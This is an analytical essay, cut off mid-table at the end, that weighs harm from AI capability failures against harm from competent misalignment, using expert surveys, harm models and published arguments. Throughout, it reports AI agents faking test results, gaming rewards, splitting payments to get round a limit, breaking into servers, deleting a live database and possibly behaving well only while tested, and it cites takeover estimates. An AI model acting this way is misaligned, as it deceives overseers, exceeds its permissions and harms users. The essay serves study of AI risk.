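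There is some reason to take minor cheating seriously. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that such cheating is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But neither source shows how often a model that cheats on Gray Swan's tasks would cause serious harm at work.

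In ordinary use, the most common harm may come from failures that agents don't report. Suppose one agent fails at 100 of every 1,000 tasks and reports every failure, while a newer one fails at 50 and reports only 10. The newer agent fails half as often, but it gives users 40 faulty results that they believe are sound, while the older agent gives them none.

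## What experts expect by 2030

Experts surveyed in late 2025 put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 at about 17%, or 9% if governments and companies take sensible precautions. With the same precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that lacks capability or robustness at between 5% and 10%. These two estimates are much closer together than the incident counts for the two risks, though they are far less certain than the percentages suggest.

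### How the survey worked

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) lists threats ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control, but few surveys had compared such risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. The list comes from the same MIT project as the incident tracker, so it includes both "lack of capability or robustness" and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

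The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then may change their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and repeating the process clears up disagreements caused by misread definitions. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 127 rated lack of capability and 125 rated misalignment.

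For each risk, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, asked how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years. Experts divided 100 points among the levels. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, the environment and democracy. These are the levels for two of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
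| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to rate it at the highest level that applied. The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophe after a pilot test and left a gap below it.

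Experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no new precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately left the second description vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### What mean severity hides

The survey's main ranking uses mean severity, which is each level multiplied by its probability (P):

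mean severity = 1 × P(negligible) + 2 × P(minor) + 3 × P(substantial) + 4 × P(severe) + 5 × P(catastrophic)

Mean severity treats every step on the scale as equal, although level 3 stops at 99 casualties and level 5 starts at a million deaths. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, and another has an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3, but most people would worry far more about the second. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide than the mean to both the worst plausible event and expected harm.

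However, Level 5 has no upper limit, so an expert who thinks misaligned AI might kill everyone gives the same answer as one who thinks it might cost $100 billion.

### The two risks side by side

Saeri and colleagues report the chance of catastrophe from misalignment with mitigations, and how much lower it is than under business as usual. For lack of capability, their general findings imply a chance between 5% and 10% with mitigations, because all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and only five others stayed above 10%. The largest falls from business as usual, including the one for misalignment, were between 8 and 10 percentage points. If the chance for lack of capability fell by no more than 8 points, it was at most about 18% under business as usual.

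| | Misalignment | Lack of capability or robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity, business as usual | At most 3.44 | At most 3.44 |
| Mean severity, with mitigations | At most 3.08 | At most 3.08 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | About 17% | 5% to 18% |
| Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | 9% | 5% to 10% |

Neither capability failures nor competent misalignment ranked among the five most severe risks, so each had a mean severity of at most 3.44, the score of the fifth-ranked risk. Mitigations lowered every risk's score by at least 0.36. MIT's interactive chart *Severity Rankings* shows how experts distributed their points across the five severity levels for each risk.

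Misalignment probably has the higher chance of catastrophe under business as usual, because lack of capability could match it only near the top of its own range. With mitigations, the chance for misalignment could be about four percentage points higher or one point lower than for lack of capability. Neither difference would be very convincing, since the 95% intervals for the five most severe risks under business as usual are 9 to 13 points wide.

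The near tie is still informative when set against the incident counts, where capability failures outnumbered misalignment by at least 32 to 1. If every catastrophe cost exactly $100 billion, the lowest figure that qualifies, the expected cost of catastrophes with mitigations would be:

9% × $100 billion = $9 billion for misalignment

5% to 10% × $100 billion = $5 billion to $10 billion for lack of capability

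By comparison, a level 3 harm costs at most $100 million even if it is certain to happen. If the experts' figures are right, catastrophes therefore account for most of the expected harm in both categories, so the record of smaller incidents should carry little weight in comparing the two.

### Moderate harm and catastrophe rank differently

Two risks can rank differently by mean severity than by chance of catastrophe. The clearest example is false or misleading information, which the survey defines as incorrect or deceptive content that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. Much of this comes from capability failures, though some may be bluffing. Its mean severity is 3.44, at least as high as misalignment's, but its chance of catastrophe under business as usual is 12.8%, compared with about 17% for misalignment.

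To see how bad experts expect each risk to be if there is no catastrophe, we can take the catastrophes out of the average:

false information: (3.44 − 0.128 × 5) ÷ 0.872 ≈ 3.2

misalignment: at most (3.44 − 0.17 × 5) ÷ 0.83 ≈ 3.1

Experts expected false information to do slightly more harm in an ordinary future and misalignment to be more dangerous in a bad one. The difference is small, and the interval for false information (8.9% to 18.1%) includes misalignment's 17%. Different groups of experts also rated the two risks, and one group may have been more pessimistic.

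When all 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), a form of misuse. Neither misalignment nor lack of capability made the top five.

### Why experts expected harm from misalignment

The most worried experts expected agents to become much more capable. One predicted that by 2030 the best models would reliably complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned agent to mount a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This expert thought such misalignment could go undetected if current practices continued. The expert expected methods for detecting covert misbehaviour to help, but thought much of the reduction in risk would come from slower progress and from rules forcing companies to adopt basic security.

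Another expert thought a growing number of narrow systems was more likely before 2030 than a single superintelligent one. Each would optimise something like profit, user engagement or the running of a power grid, and they would cause many smaller harms. The expert therefore put more points on the middle of the scale. The health-care algorithm and the social media feeds follow a similar pattern, and such harms could add up to very large losses without any one system causing a disaster.

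One expert did not think AI tools were advanced enough to create their own goals, and another said that any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model. A third replied that an AI system can pursue a goal without forming it the way a person does, and gave the example of a coding agent that had deleted part of a live database while working through a list of subtasks. The third expert wrote that the damage to a small company might be a few thousand dollars, but the same mistake in an aviation agency's passenger records would cause "mayhem".

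This disagreement may make the average misleading. If 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and 25 put it at 65%, the average would be 17%, although no expert gave an estimate close to that. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and that they disagreed more about risks like misalignment, which have no historical record on which to base estimates.

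### Why experts expected harm from incapable systems

The argument about harm from lack of capability was mainly about where people would use unreliable systems. One expert expected AI to keep inventing facts and failing on unusual inputs, and thought the most likely result was substantial harm, for instance through bad advice in health care or finance. Severe harm could follow if people relied too heavily on poorly tested systems. A catastrophe would require fragile AI in national infrastructure or defence without a backup. The expert thought stress tests, fail-safe design and human oversight would reduce most of the harm to the minor or substantial levels.

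One expert expected that companies would ignore rare cases in their rush to release models, especially in finance, and that people who use the models uncritically would make poor decisions. Another said the company that deploys a system is mainly responsible for matching it to the right task, but added that developers do not clearly tell those companies what their models can and cannot do.

These reasons fit the record fairly well up to level 3. One death is enough to reach that level, and crashes of automated vehicles had passed it before the survey began. The step to level 5 is much larger, and the route the experts describe depends on decisions about infrastructure and weapons that people have not yet made.

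There is also a less dramatic route. The question asked about harm over five years without making clear whether many small losses should be added together. If they should, errors that cost the world $20 billion a year would amount to a catastrophe by 2030:

$20 billion × 5 = $100 billion

At least some experts added harms together. One, rating a different risk, counted all the extra casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another asked whether to count all the harm from a flawed system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI, and gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so makes them less likely to receive a transplant. Experts who made different choices about what to count would have given very different figures for the same expected failures.

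### Overlapping categories

Some experts distinguished the two risks differently from the working test. One attributed most performance failures to brittle behaviour and counted sycophancy among them, although sycophancy is competent misalignment if training rewarded it. The expert who gave the database example treated the deletion as misalignment, but it may have been partly a mistake, as in the Replit case.

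A larger overlap comes from "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", the risk with the highest mean severity. Experts gave it a 21.5% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. Its definition covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and systems that fail, so it includes some misuse and part of both categories compared here. Nobody can say how much of the risk comes from each. If most of its catastrophes involved misaligned systems, misalignment would be clearly ahead of lack of capability.

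The overlap also rules out adding the risks together. Experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these were 18 independent risks of exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

If all 18 figures described the same possible catastrophe, its chance would be only 10%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the figures into one.

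### How far to trust the numbers

Experts who agree to take a survey on AI risk may be more worried about that risk than other experts. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Experts rated only their own specialities, so the figure for misalignment comes largely from people who chose to work on it. The same is true of the figure for lack of capability, so this bias could raise both figures without changing their order much.

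Knowing about AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Research on long-range forecasts has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though those tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. They also say their survey results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, and cite a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question is weak support because 1,000 deaths is a thousandth of the survey's threshold.

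The experts also answered before much of the evidence on agents existed. They finished in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and only nine of them worked at leading AI companies, where they might have seen unpublished tests. The break-in would probably rate as minor or substantial on the survey's scale, so it provides no direct evidence about catastrophes. But it involved hundreds of agents and lasted several days, which is part of what the most worried expert had predicted for 2030. The same experts would probably give misalignment a higher figure today.

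## How the balance could shift as AI becomes more capable

Competent misalignment will probably cause a growing share of the harm from AI, because greater skill prevents capability failures but does much less to stop a system from pursuing the wrong objective. It may still not overtake capability failures by 2030, because people are giving AI systems harder work with less supervision, which creates new ways for them to fail.

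### A simple model of harm

The same formula applies to both kinds of failure:

harm = number of uses × rate of harmful failures × average damage per failure

Suppose, with invented figures, that people use AI systems 100 million times a year. One use in 100,000 leads to a harmful error that no one catches in time, costing $1,000, and one in 10 million leads to a misaligned action costing $10,000. A few years later, people use AI ten times as much. Each use is now a fifth as likely to lead to such an error, but just as likely as before to lead to a misaligned action.

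| | Capability failures | Competent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year, at first | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harm a year, at first | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Events a year, later | 2,000 | 100 |
| Harm a year, later | $2 million | $1 million |

Capability failures do twice as much harm as before, even though the systems are five times as reliable. Harm from misalignment grows tenfold, and it would exceed the harm from capability failures if the average damage per misalignment event more than doubled, to over $20,000.

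The number of uses multiplies both totals, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Wider use changes the comparison only if the new uses differ from the old ones, for instance by involving harder tasks or higher stakes. The next table shows how other assumptions would change the later figures.

| Change to the later period | Capability failures | Competent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $1 million |
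| Each misaligned action costs three times as much | $2 million | $3 million |
| Both kinds of event cost three times as much | $6 million | $3 million |
| Misaligned actions also become a fifth as common | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Errors stay as common as before because tasks are harder | $10 million | $1 million |
| Errors become a twentieth as common | $500,000 | $1 million |

The evidence doesn't settle which row is most realistic. Waymo's low crash rates suggest that errors can become much rarer, but in tests of AI agents, reliability improved only slightly over two years. Cheating rates vary widely between developers and have no clear relationship with capability, so assuming a constant rate of misaligned actions is only a convenient guess.

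The average damage is even harder to estimate, because a rare disaster could dominate it. Suppose one misaligned action in 1,000 costs $100 million and the rest still cost $10,000. The average rises to about $110,000, and the expected harm from 100 events rises from $1 million to $11 million. But there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 events is a disaster:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

In nine years out of ten, the records would show capability failures doing twice as much harm as misalignment, even though misalignment would be more than five times as harmful on average.

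### Does skill make misalignment worse?

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues from existing systems that the risk from misalignment grows as AI becomes more capable. One example is an agent OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, so OpenAI used the score as the reward. The agent found a place where it could circle endlessly, crashing into a wall and another boat, and scored more than it could have by racing.

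Dung gives two reasons to think the agent did not just lack skill. Racing normally is easier than finding the exact movements that exploit the scoring, and a less skilled agent might have raced as intended because it never found the exploit. He concludes that when a system behaves badly because it is more capable, the cause must be misalignment.

His other main example is less convincing. Early versions of ChatGPT made false statements, including that 47 is larger than 64. Dung counts these as misalignment partly because a small change to a prompt can improve a model's answers, which suggests that the model already had the knowledge. But sensitivity to wording is also a lack of robustness, and a more capable model with the same training would probably get the comparison right.

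Dung expects misalignment to become harder to detect as systems improve. If an AI system writes scientific papers too advanced for its reviewers to follow, they may be unable to tell a discovery from a plausible fabrication. He also expects better systems to find more ways to exploit a flawed reward. A system that understands how people train and test it might behave well to avoid being corrected, until it can misbehave safely.

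He also considers two reasons the risk might be low. First, misaligned systems tend to be less useful, so companies have less reason to deploy them. Second, some misalignment comes from a model learning too little from its feedback, which greater capability could correct. A more capable chatbot should be better at predicting which answers its human raters would reject, even in situations that never came up in training. But even a model that learns perfectly from its raters will repeat any falsehood they believe.

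Dung is most concerned about AI that outperforms people in important domains and could resist correction. His older examples can't show how soon such problems will arise. The agents that tried to deceive an automated scorer in 2026 are better evidence that more skilled AI can exploit rewards in more elaborate ways, though those agents were not trying to escape human control.

### Access and safeguards

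Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* More capable systems are more likely to become seriously misaligned, meaning that they deceive their developers and secretly work against them. Companies will also use them more and give them wider access and less supervision. And the systems will be better at causing harm, for instance by sabotaging computer security or escaping their developers' control.

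Greenblatt gives rough guesses of how large the risk would be if developers made no particular effort against hidden misalignment. He expresses each guess as an equivalent chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems end up with power over the world.

| What the AI systems can do | Equivalent chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Make AI research three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make AI research ten times as fast | About 5% |
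| Fully automate AI research | 25% |

From the first row to the second, research speed roughly triples and the risk rises 20-fold. Greenblatt calls the numbers very uncertain and thinks the risk would be substantially lower if people could still read the systems' reasoning. The numbers are also not forecasts, because developers are already taking some precautions.

A sceptic could reply that wider access makes mistakes more harmful too. An agent with control of a company's bank account can lose money through bad arithmetic as easily as through a bad objective. Greenblatt's point about access therefore doesn't show that misalignment will overtake capability failures as a source of harm.

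The effect of safeguards is a better reason to expect a shift, because ordinary precautions should stop a larger share of mistakes than of misaligned actions. Suppose a company blocks any payment over $500. The limit will stop an agent that misplaces a decimal point and tries to pay $5,000 instead of $50, but an agent determined to complete a forbidden purchase might split it into ten smaller payments. Greater skill makes such mistakes rarer and makes misaligned agents better at getting around the limit.

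This argument depends on agents pursuing a goal persistently enough to work around a barrier. Some have done so, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But Greenblatt doesn't think current models have a long-term plan to work against people, so the kind of misalignment behind his largest figures is still a prediction.

### Optimising part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical argument that skill can be dangerous. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point increasing one means reducing another.

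Their example is a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Its designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality. The table uses an invented starting point and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

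| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes the feed better, because it raises revenue from a very low level and reduces well-being only slightly. After that, its score keeps rising while the true value falls. Diversity and well-being end at zero because keeping any of either would use resources that could raise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its lowest possible value.

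Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective is certain to be very harmful. For any given level of true value, however low, optimisation eventually pushes the true value down to that level or below, whatever method the system uses, if two conditions hold. First, the states that are both achievable and at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

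In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth finds these conditions both too weak and too strong. They don't guarantee harm, because the omitted attribute may reach its floor before much damage is done. In his example, a world's value is the sum of its happiness and beauty, and an optimiser that considers only happiness ends with a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if both started at 3, but a small gain if both started at 2. The conditions also exclude cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, though optimisation could clearly do harm there too.

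Neth proposes a simpler condition. Some omitted attribute must currently be above its minimum, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the present one. The feed meets this condition because the highest possible true value with diversity at zero is 17.3, below the starting value of 18. So if the system optimises for long enough, the feed will end up worse than it began.

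Neither version of the result gives a timescale for this. A real feed could still be in the early stage where optimisation helps, or have passed the best point years ago. The theorem supports the claim that greater skill can eventually make a bad objective more harmful, but it does not show whether this will happen before 2030.

### Would a better objective solve the problem?

One reply to the theorem is that developers change an objective when the results get worse. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can keep getting more of what they actually value by updating the objective regularly, provided the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can react. Each update should include the attributes that matter most at that moment.

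Neth objects that this requires people to measure the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure. A less demanding approach is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse. That should work for a chatbot whose flattery users notice immediately. It's less promising for a feed, because after years of research people still disagree about whether feeds do lasting harm.

Even an objective that includes everything people value could be dangerous if it weighs those things wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's AI manager whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective gives too much weight to the number of meals, the manager might buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

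They also show how a system could agree with people almost everywhere and still choose a disaster. Two switches at a railway junction have four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An AI controller could value the other three exactly as people do but give the crash the highest value of all. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings:

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

The controller could agree with people about every setting except one, and a powerful enough optimiser would choose that one. A test on randomly chosen settings would almost certainly miss the problem.

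Cross and colleagues stress that they show only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. An objective that is perfect except for one enormous error seems contrived, but mistakes in rewards may be more common when they resemble something useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that should reach a final goal but also receives a small reward for an intermediate step. In its example, the reward for the step is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but the system can keep collecting it by staying there. The system never moves on to the goal, because a long period without reward would follow.

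Another objection is that these models are outdated because they treat an objective as a short list of quantities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey what they mean to a computer, and could not ten years ago. A modern language model would understand that Midas still wanted to eat.

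But a model that understands what people want may still not do it, because training can reward the wrong things, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could explain in writing why the attack was outside their task. Better understanding should prevent harm from misread instructions, which is a capability failure, but it leaves flawed rewards largely unfixed.

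### Harder work and less checking

The case for capability failures staying larger begins with how people respond to better tools. In the model above, errors became a fifth as common on the same mix of tasks. Suppose customers then use half of their billion uses for new tasks on which errors are five times as likely. The new tasks have the old error rate of one in 100,000, and the total is:

(500 million ÷ 500,000) + (500 million ÷ 100,000) = 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000 errors

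At $1,000 each, these cost $6 million, three times as much as if people had kept to easier work. Less checking, as in the earlier medical example, would raise the total further.

Hard tasks may also increase misalignment, because agents seem to cheat most when they cannot do a task honestly. If the new tasks made misaligned actions five times as common as well, harm from misalignment would also triple, to $3 million, and the ratio would still be two to one. Harder work would raise capability failures' share of the harm only if it increased mistakes more than cheating. That seems plausible for medical advice or driving, where there is often no scoring program to fool, but less so for long programming tasks.

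### Systems that do not work but stay in use

Harm from capability failures would fall if companies and governments learned which software worked and stopped using what performed badly. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that they often don't. It examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which reports blamed harm on a failure of technology that its makers or users described as AI or data-driven.

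In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Indiana's governor persisted with a $1.4 billion project to automate welfare, which led to a 54% increase in denied applications.

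As Raji and colleagues' cases show, the people harmed by these systems' errors had not chosen the software. Someone on benefits can't switch to another state's fraud detector, and appeals don't always help. In Idaho, officials reviewing cuts to disability assistance felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results. The formula's developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and data that made no sense.

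Some failures would persist even if AI improved greatly, because the task itself is impossible. No model can reliably identify criminals from their faces, since there is no plausible connection between facial features and criminality. Predicting crime is also very difficult when the available data mostly record where police patrolled and which victims came forward. Organisations may still buy such products if sellers exaggerate what they can do, and AI's reputation for excelling in other fields could make those claims easier to believe.

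Raji and colleagues also argue that fears about alignment assume the industry can make AI do whatever its designers specify. AI would have to work before working too well could be a danger. This objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Agents have since proved skilful enough to break into a company's servers while still failing at their assigned task, so misalignment can cause harm before AI is reliable.

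These cases can't show how common dysfunctional systems are, because the researchers selected them for having failed. Many involved simple software, and buyers may have learned from them. Some might not be capability failures. Raji and colleagues note that public agencies can use AI as a smokescreen for unpopular policies, and if a government's real aim is to spend less on welfare, software that denies more applications serves that aim. At most, the cases show that a high error rate doesn't by itself remove a system from use, especially when the errors harm people other than those who decide whether to keep it.

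### Would misaligned systems fail early?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect a system that badly misreads its goals to fail while the stakes are low, because organisations give systems important work only after those systems have done well at less important work. They give the example of a robot told to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

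They add that systems trained to maximise a single score, like the boat in CoastRunners, would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun making a similar argument in 2023, that customers and regulators would press companies hard to get rid of unaligned systems.

Driverless cars provide some support. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo had the strongest safety record and became the market leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and then closed. But four or five companies are a small sample, and their failures were mostly capability failures, which cause visible crashes that are easy to blame on a particular company.

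Market pressure failed to correct the harms of social media feeds. Those harms are difficult to trace to a product, researchers still dispute them, and regulators have been slow to act. Much competent misalignment resembles this case more than a car crash, where the harm is easier to trace. A health-care algorithm that predicts costs, or a chatbot that flatters its users, can look successful to the organisation that pays for it. Market pressure may therefore remove mistakes faster than it removes objectives that serve the buyer but hurt someone else.

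This argument is also in tension with the evidence from Michigan and Indiana. Organisations that test systems carefully and drop the bad ones should catch many capability failures too. If they keep using systems that plainly don't work, we can't count on them to reject misaligned ones. Early testing shifts the balance only if it catches one kind of failure more easily than the other.

Frequency is one reason it might catch mistakes more easily. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about 3 ÷ (failure rate) trials, by the same reasoning as in the calculation of how far a driverless fleet must travel. With the invented rates from the start of the section:

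3 ÷ (1 in 100,000) = 300,000 uses to find a harmful error

3 ÷ (1 in 10 million) = 30 million uses to find a misaligned action

A modest trial would reveal the errors but would probably miss the misaligned actions. Some misalignment is far more common, though. In some tests, agents have cheated in a large share of runs, and that behavior should be easy to find.

Low-stakes trials are least informative about a system that behaves differently when the stakes rise. Dung worries about systems that recognise when people are testing them. Such a system would pass every trial, which directly challenges the argument from early failure. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and secure computer networks against whatever gets through. These measures could well work, but the protection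 would then come from people looking for hidden misalignment, not from the normal process of adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in areas where errors are dangerous, which would limit both kinds of harm, though their analysis excludes military AI. They don't expect the transition to be smooth. Derek Thompson reports their view that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. For AI, that period could easily last beyond 2030.

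## What the comparison implies for research priorities

Research priorities should depend on how much harm extra work would prevent, given what other people already do, rather than simply on which problem causes more harm. By that standard, misalignment probably deserves a larger share of research money than its share of recorded harm. The argument is weaker for faults that customers would notice anyway, and some of the most useful research reduces both kinds of harm.

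### What extra money would achieve

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose capability failures cost the world $10 billion a year and competent misalignment costs $1 billion. Companies and governments spend $5 billion a year on preventing capability failures, but only $50 million on preventing misalignment. Each 1% increase in spending on either problem reduces the harm from that problem by 0.1%. A foundation has $10 million to give.

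| | Capability failures | Competent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm a year | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Current spending | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Increase in spending from the grant | 0.2% | 20% |
| Reduction in harm | 0.02% | 2% |
| Harm prevented a year | $2 million | $20 million |

The grant prevents ten times as much harm if it goes to the smaller problem. In general:

harm prevented = responsiveness × current harm × (extra spending ÷ current spending)

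If a 1% rise in spending would reduce harm by the same percentage for both problems, extra money would do more good on the problem with more harm per dollar already spent. Here that problem is misalignment, with $20 of harm per dollar spent, compared with $2 for capability failures.

Other assumptions could easily remove the difference. If misalignment research were only a tenth as effective, the grant would prevent $2 million of harm whichever problem it funded. If only $500 million of the $5 billion went to preventing failures that hurt people, and the rest to making products more impressive, the grant would prevent $20 million either way. Current harm should also include the expected cost of disasters that have not happened yet, which nobody can estimate well.

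### How research effort is divided

Roytburg and Miller (2025) provide some of the best public data on research effort in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find those about AI safety or AI ethics. Safety covered topics such as reward hacking, loss of control and robustness, while ethics covered fairness, accountability and transparency.

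| Topic | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Both | 609 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 95,887 | 93.7% |

This division differs from the one between misalignment and capability failures. Safety papers include work on how models handle unfamiliar data, which reduces capability failures, and a paper on bias could concern either kind of harm. But at most 3.4% of the papers dealt with safety, and only some of those dealt with misalignment. Many of the rest presumably tried to make models more accurate, which can prevent mistakes as a by-product. Misalignment therefore seems to get much less attention than capability failures.

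The near tie between safety and ethics depends partly on which conferences were included. Two ethics conferences contributed 1,473 papers to the collection, while one on secure and trustworthy machine learning contributed 130. The collection also excludes preprints and companies' technical reports, and it covers numbers of papers rather than spending. Spending is harder to divide, because a single training run can make a model both more accurate and less likely to cheat.

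### The case for putting misalignment first

Companies lose customers when their products make obvious mistakes. If a coding assistant keeps breaking programs, its developer will work on the problem without a grant. If a university team finds a fix six months before the developer would have, the team prevents six months of harm, however long the fix stays in use.

Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves mistakes largely to standard engineering practice. Shah and colleagues argue that methods such as testing should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Those methods have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they acknowledge that this is partly because "severe" is such a high bar. They recommend four precautions against AI mistakes:

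- making AI systems more capable
- keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes
- using automatic "shields" that check whether an action is safe
- releasing systems in stages

AI companies already have every reason to take the first of these precautions.

They think misalignment needs separate research because the system itself may work against the safeguards. They would try to train an aligned model but also prepare for that training to fail, by monitoring the model and restricting its access as if it were an untrusted employee. They want these protections ready before there is clear evidence of danger. Since they find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, they favour methods that developers could quickly add to current systems.

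Their argument covers only harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity, and they say that other risks matter too, so it is not a reason to neglect wrongful arrests or missed diagnoses. Standard engineering also protects people only if companies practise it. Uber had stopped sending a second operator in its test cars before the Tempe crash, although having a second person watch the road is a standard precaution.

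### The case for capability failures

The commercial argument assumes that the people harmed are the customers. Often they are not, and this is true of both kinds of failure.

| | The customer is harmed | Someone else is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | A coding agent writes programs that crash | A fraud detector accuses innocent people |
| Competent misalignment | A coding agent fakes its test results | A cost-predicting algorithm passes over sicker patients |

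Companies have the strongest reason to fix the programs that crash, and some reason to fix the faked results once customers find out about them. People accused of benefit fraud in Michigan could not switch to another provider, so they have as strong a case for outside help as the patients whom the cost-predicting algorithm passed over. A grant-maker looking for neglected problems should therefore consider who is harmed and whether they can pressure the seller to fix the problem, as well as which kind of failure is involved.

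Known faults can also last for years. More than 100 health-care organisations still had Epic's old sepsis model three years after the company released a better one. More research on predicting sepsis would not help their patients much, because the better model already exists. Independent audits, purchasing rules and a working appeals process would probably do more, but they get less attention from AI researchers than new models do.

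Research on existing harms is also easier to evaluate. Wong and colleagues could compare two sepsis models against the records of real patients and count the false alarms. Nobody can do the same for a technique meant to stop a future system from secretly plotting against its developers, so money could go to a useless technique for a long time. This objection applies mainly to misalignment that nobody has yet observed. Researchers can already measure sycophancy and reward hacking, though not always well.

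### Safety scores that improve by themselves

A model can do better on a safety test just because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how often this happens. They scored each model's capability by combining its results on tests of things like mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

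| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
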